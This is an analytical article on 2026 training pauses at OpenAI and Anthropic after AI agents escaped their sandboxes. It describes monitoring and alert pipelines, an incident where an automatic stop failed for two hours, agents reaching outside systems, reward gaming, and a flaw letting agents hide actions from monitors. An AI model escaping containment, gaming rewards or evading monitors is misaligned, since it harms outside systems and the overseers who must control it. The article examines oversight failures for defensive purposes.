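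| Period | What OpenAI stopped | What it kept running or brought back first |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | the container service; advanced models with code execution or internet tools in research clusters | a restricted way of executing code; workloads it had cleared individually |
| Two weeks from late July | RL training on the latest models meant for release | smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
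| Until 28 August | the largest planned RL run | smaller runs and tests of behaviour and safeguards |
| August | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra work that did; safety and alignment research moved to the new systems first |
| 20 September to 1 October | training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | security repairs, attack tests on its own systems, a review of past incidents |

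OpenAI said in August that it had not paused all research, training or customer products. It used the smaller runs to help decide when to end the hold, because it wanted to see how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked before it started the large run. But small runs, like the low-speed trial of a repaired robot, can miss misbehaviour that appears only at full scale.

Moving safety research first also made sense, because researchers who study why models misbehave usually need to run them. Stopping the models completely would have delayed some of the work needed to restart them.

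### Alerts, and what they cost

Before July, OpenAI monitored its internal deployments and its most advanced RL runs, but not every run or test that used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also required it whenever Astra uses tools.

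OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been violated, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. About an hour can therefore pass between detection and a pause, in addition to the time the system takes to detect the activity.

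The rule puts the burden of proof on continuing. That is right for a training run, where a needless stop mostly costs computing time.

Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, while OpenAI's August post only expects staff to act. The difference matters if the staff are slow.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If monitoring has to share the same computers, a workload that used all of them is left with 100/120 of their capacity, or about 83%, which is a noticeable loss for a laboratory racing its competitors.

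### The stop that came two hours late

On 20 September, a model in training escaped again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that an agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. The agent sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France", according to *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

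The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The Bloomberg story confirms that the acknowledgement took three minutes, that the automatic stop failed and that the delay was more than two hours. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* confirms the times for the alert and the acknowledgement.

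If this alert had the highest priority, OpenAI's August rule called for a pause within 45 minutes of the agent getting out. The run did not stop until about two hours after that, even though detection had worked well and a human was already looking at the problem.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services, and that the monitoring system had not assigned all of these cases the expected severity. Some alerts were also misread because an agent's failure to get the information it requested was treated as a sign that it hadn't got out, even though its requests had left the sandbox. This test is unreliable because an agent can get out without obtaining any information.

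Still, OpenAI now notices trouble far sooner than it did in June.

| Incident | Time until OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government health portal, 18 June | 54 days | OpenAI informed the government after another 30 days |
| Hugging Face, July | about a week | OpenAI moved to shut the agents down |
| Public chatbot, 20 September | about 15 minutes | staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later |

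Three incidents are too few to show a trend, and including the cases that monitoring missed in September would lengthen the average. OpenAI has some further evidence from replaying the recorded July activity through its new system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had been as slow to stop the run as they were in September, it would have ended about three hours after the escape, more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI knew about this attack when it ran the test, and an agent with a shorter route to its target might need much less than 30 hours.

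### How did training restart?

According to Kahn, OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September and said it would end only after the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). TechSpot describes a pause on training, evaluation and running the most capable models with tools. But Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Kahn that "all inference" for those models had stopped, which would include running them without tools.

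OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said so on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days, so the pause must have begun on 20 September, the day of the incident.

In between, OpenAI added a second, independent barrier, so that either one alone should prevent a repeat of the incident. It also set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and improved its shutdown system. It adds that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would see, and in September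 seeing an escape was not enough to stop it.

It is also unclear which models carried out the attacks. If the most capable models were on hold, weaker ones may have tested the barriers meant to contain the most capable. If OpenAI made an exception for the tests, it was running the models it trusted least against defences it had not finished repairing. I find the second option easier to defend, as long as the tests took place inside another sandbox, because tests with weaker models provide little evidence that the barriers would contain the most capable ones.

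Outsiders have not confirmed the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked in September whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid" on it. The extra flaws found during the pause suggest a serious search, but only OpenAI can say whether it went far enough.

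OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped its sandbox. It plans to start a new training run with more alignment work, because a saved copy of the model would keep any bad habits it had learned, even after the sandbox was repaired.

### Anthropic paused the riskiest work

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during outside tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks the company also paused higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks on which models train. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized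 actions* (2026) reports the same pauses.

By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the RL training were running again. Some high-risk environments stayed on hold until people could review them or an improved monitor was ready.

While the evaluations were paused, Anthropic searched its recent test records for escapes. It found no model that had broken out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. To test the repairs, Anthropic, too, kept some models running and had unreleased ones try to escape from the stronger sandboxes.

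Its new monitor for evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the problem OpenAI had in September, because stopping the action doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds to the alert. However, the monitor must recognise the action in time, and a false alarm ends a harmless test.

Holding individual environments makes sense if they cause the misbehavior, and Anthropic has some evidence that they do. It trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. But another language model simulated all the tools, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

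The company had also paused parts of its work before the July disclosures. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after signs that the model was learning to game its rewards, and restarted from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

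Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this began in early April, months before the incidents came to light. Gizmodo gives the same date. Some researchers also moved to security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, where the July incidents occurred.

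### Do pauses help attackers or defenders?

A model that can find a software flaw helps whoever uses it first. Critics argue that pauses and access limits take tools away from defenders while attackers carry on. Supporters reply that defenders need the time to secure their systems.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the critics' general case in a 2023 essay, arguing that people should answer misuse of AI with existing laws and AI-based defences, including in cybersecurity. Direct complaints about the 2026 pauses are harder to verify. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, an unsigned summary, mentions researchers who said they had lost their limited access under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It names none of them, so this is weak evidence.

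Better evidence for the critics comes from OpenAI's own pause. The agents testing the company's defences found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now done so. Defenders without such agents might have kept using the old version for months.

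The same discovery helps the supporters' case, because OpenAI made it during a pause, while testing its security. OpenAI's wider review has also led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In July the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, so pausing them removed a threat to defenders as well as a tool they might have used.

Both companies present their pauses as a way to let safeguards catch up. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was committed to higher safety standards even when they slowed its development, according to Outlook Business. Anthropic writes that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that a temporary pause by one company was far from enough and that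 governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a pause in training and a limit on access as the same thing. Suppose defenders normally get a new model 60 days before attackers have anything as good. A laboratory then pauses training for 25 days, about the length of OpenAI's two training pauses combined. If the pause delays only the defenders, their lead shrinks to 35 days. If it delays both sides equally, the lead stays at 60 days. If the laboratory instead limits access, letting vetted defenders use a finished model while its public release waits 25 days, their lead grows to 85 days.

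Critics worry about the first case, which is plausible when one laboratory pauses alone and attackers can use a rival's model. Coordination would bring the result closer to the second case. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in August for tools to coordinate pacing across laboratories and countries, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also wants a coordinated mechanism that others can verify.

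Restricted-access programmes aim for the third case. Around the time Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly, it set up Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. Anthropic's public models block requests such as writing malware or attack code. Some selected partners get models with those safeguards reduced or removed for defensive work. A defender may need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, which a public model might refuse to do.

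The models in the July and August incidents were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure the models' capabilities. Anthropic now asks organisations that test such models to use a sealed sandbox with no internet access by default, check it before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what is out of bounds and monitor the model in real time. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

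It therefore seems better to keep vetted defenders' access open during a training pause, provided their work meets the same monitoring rules as the laboratory's own. If the fault is in the model they are using or in the monitoring, their access may have to stop too. In that case they need warning and a fallback tool, because the systems they protect will still be under attack.
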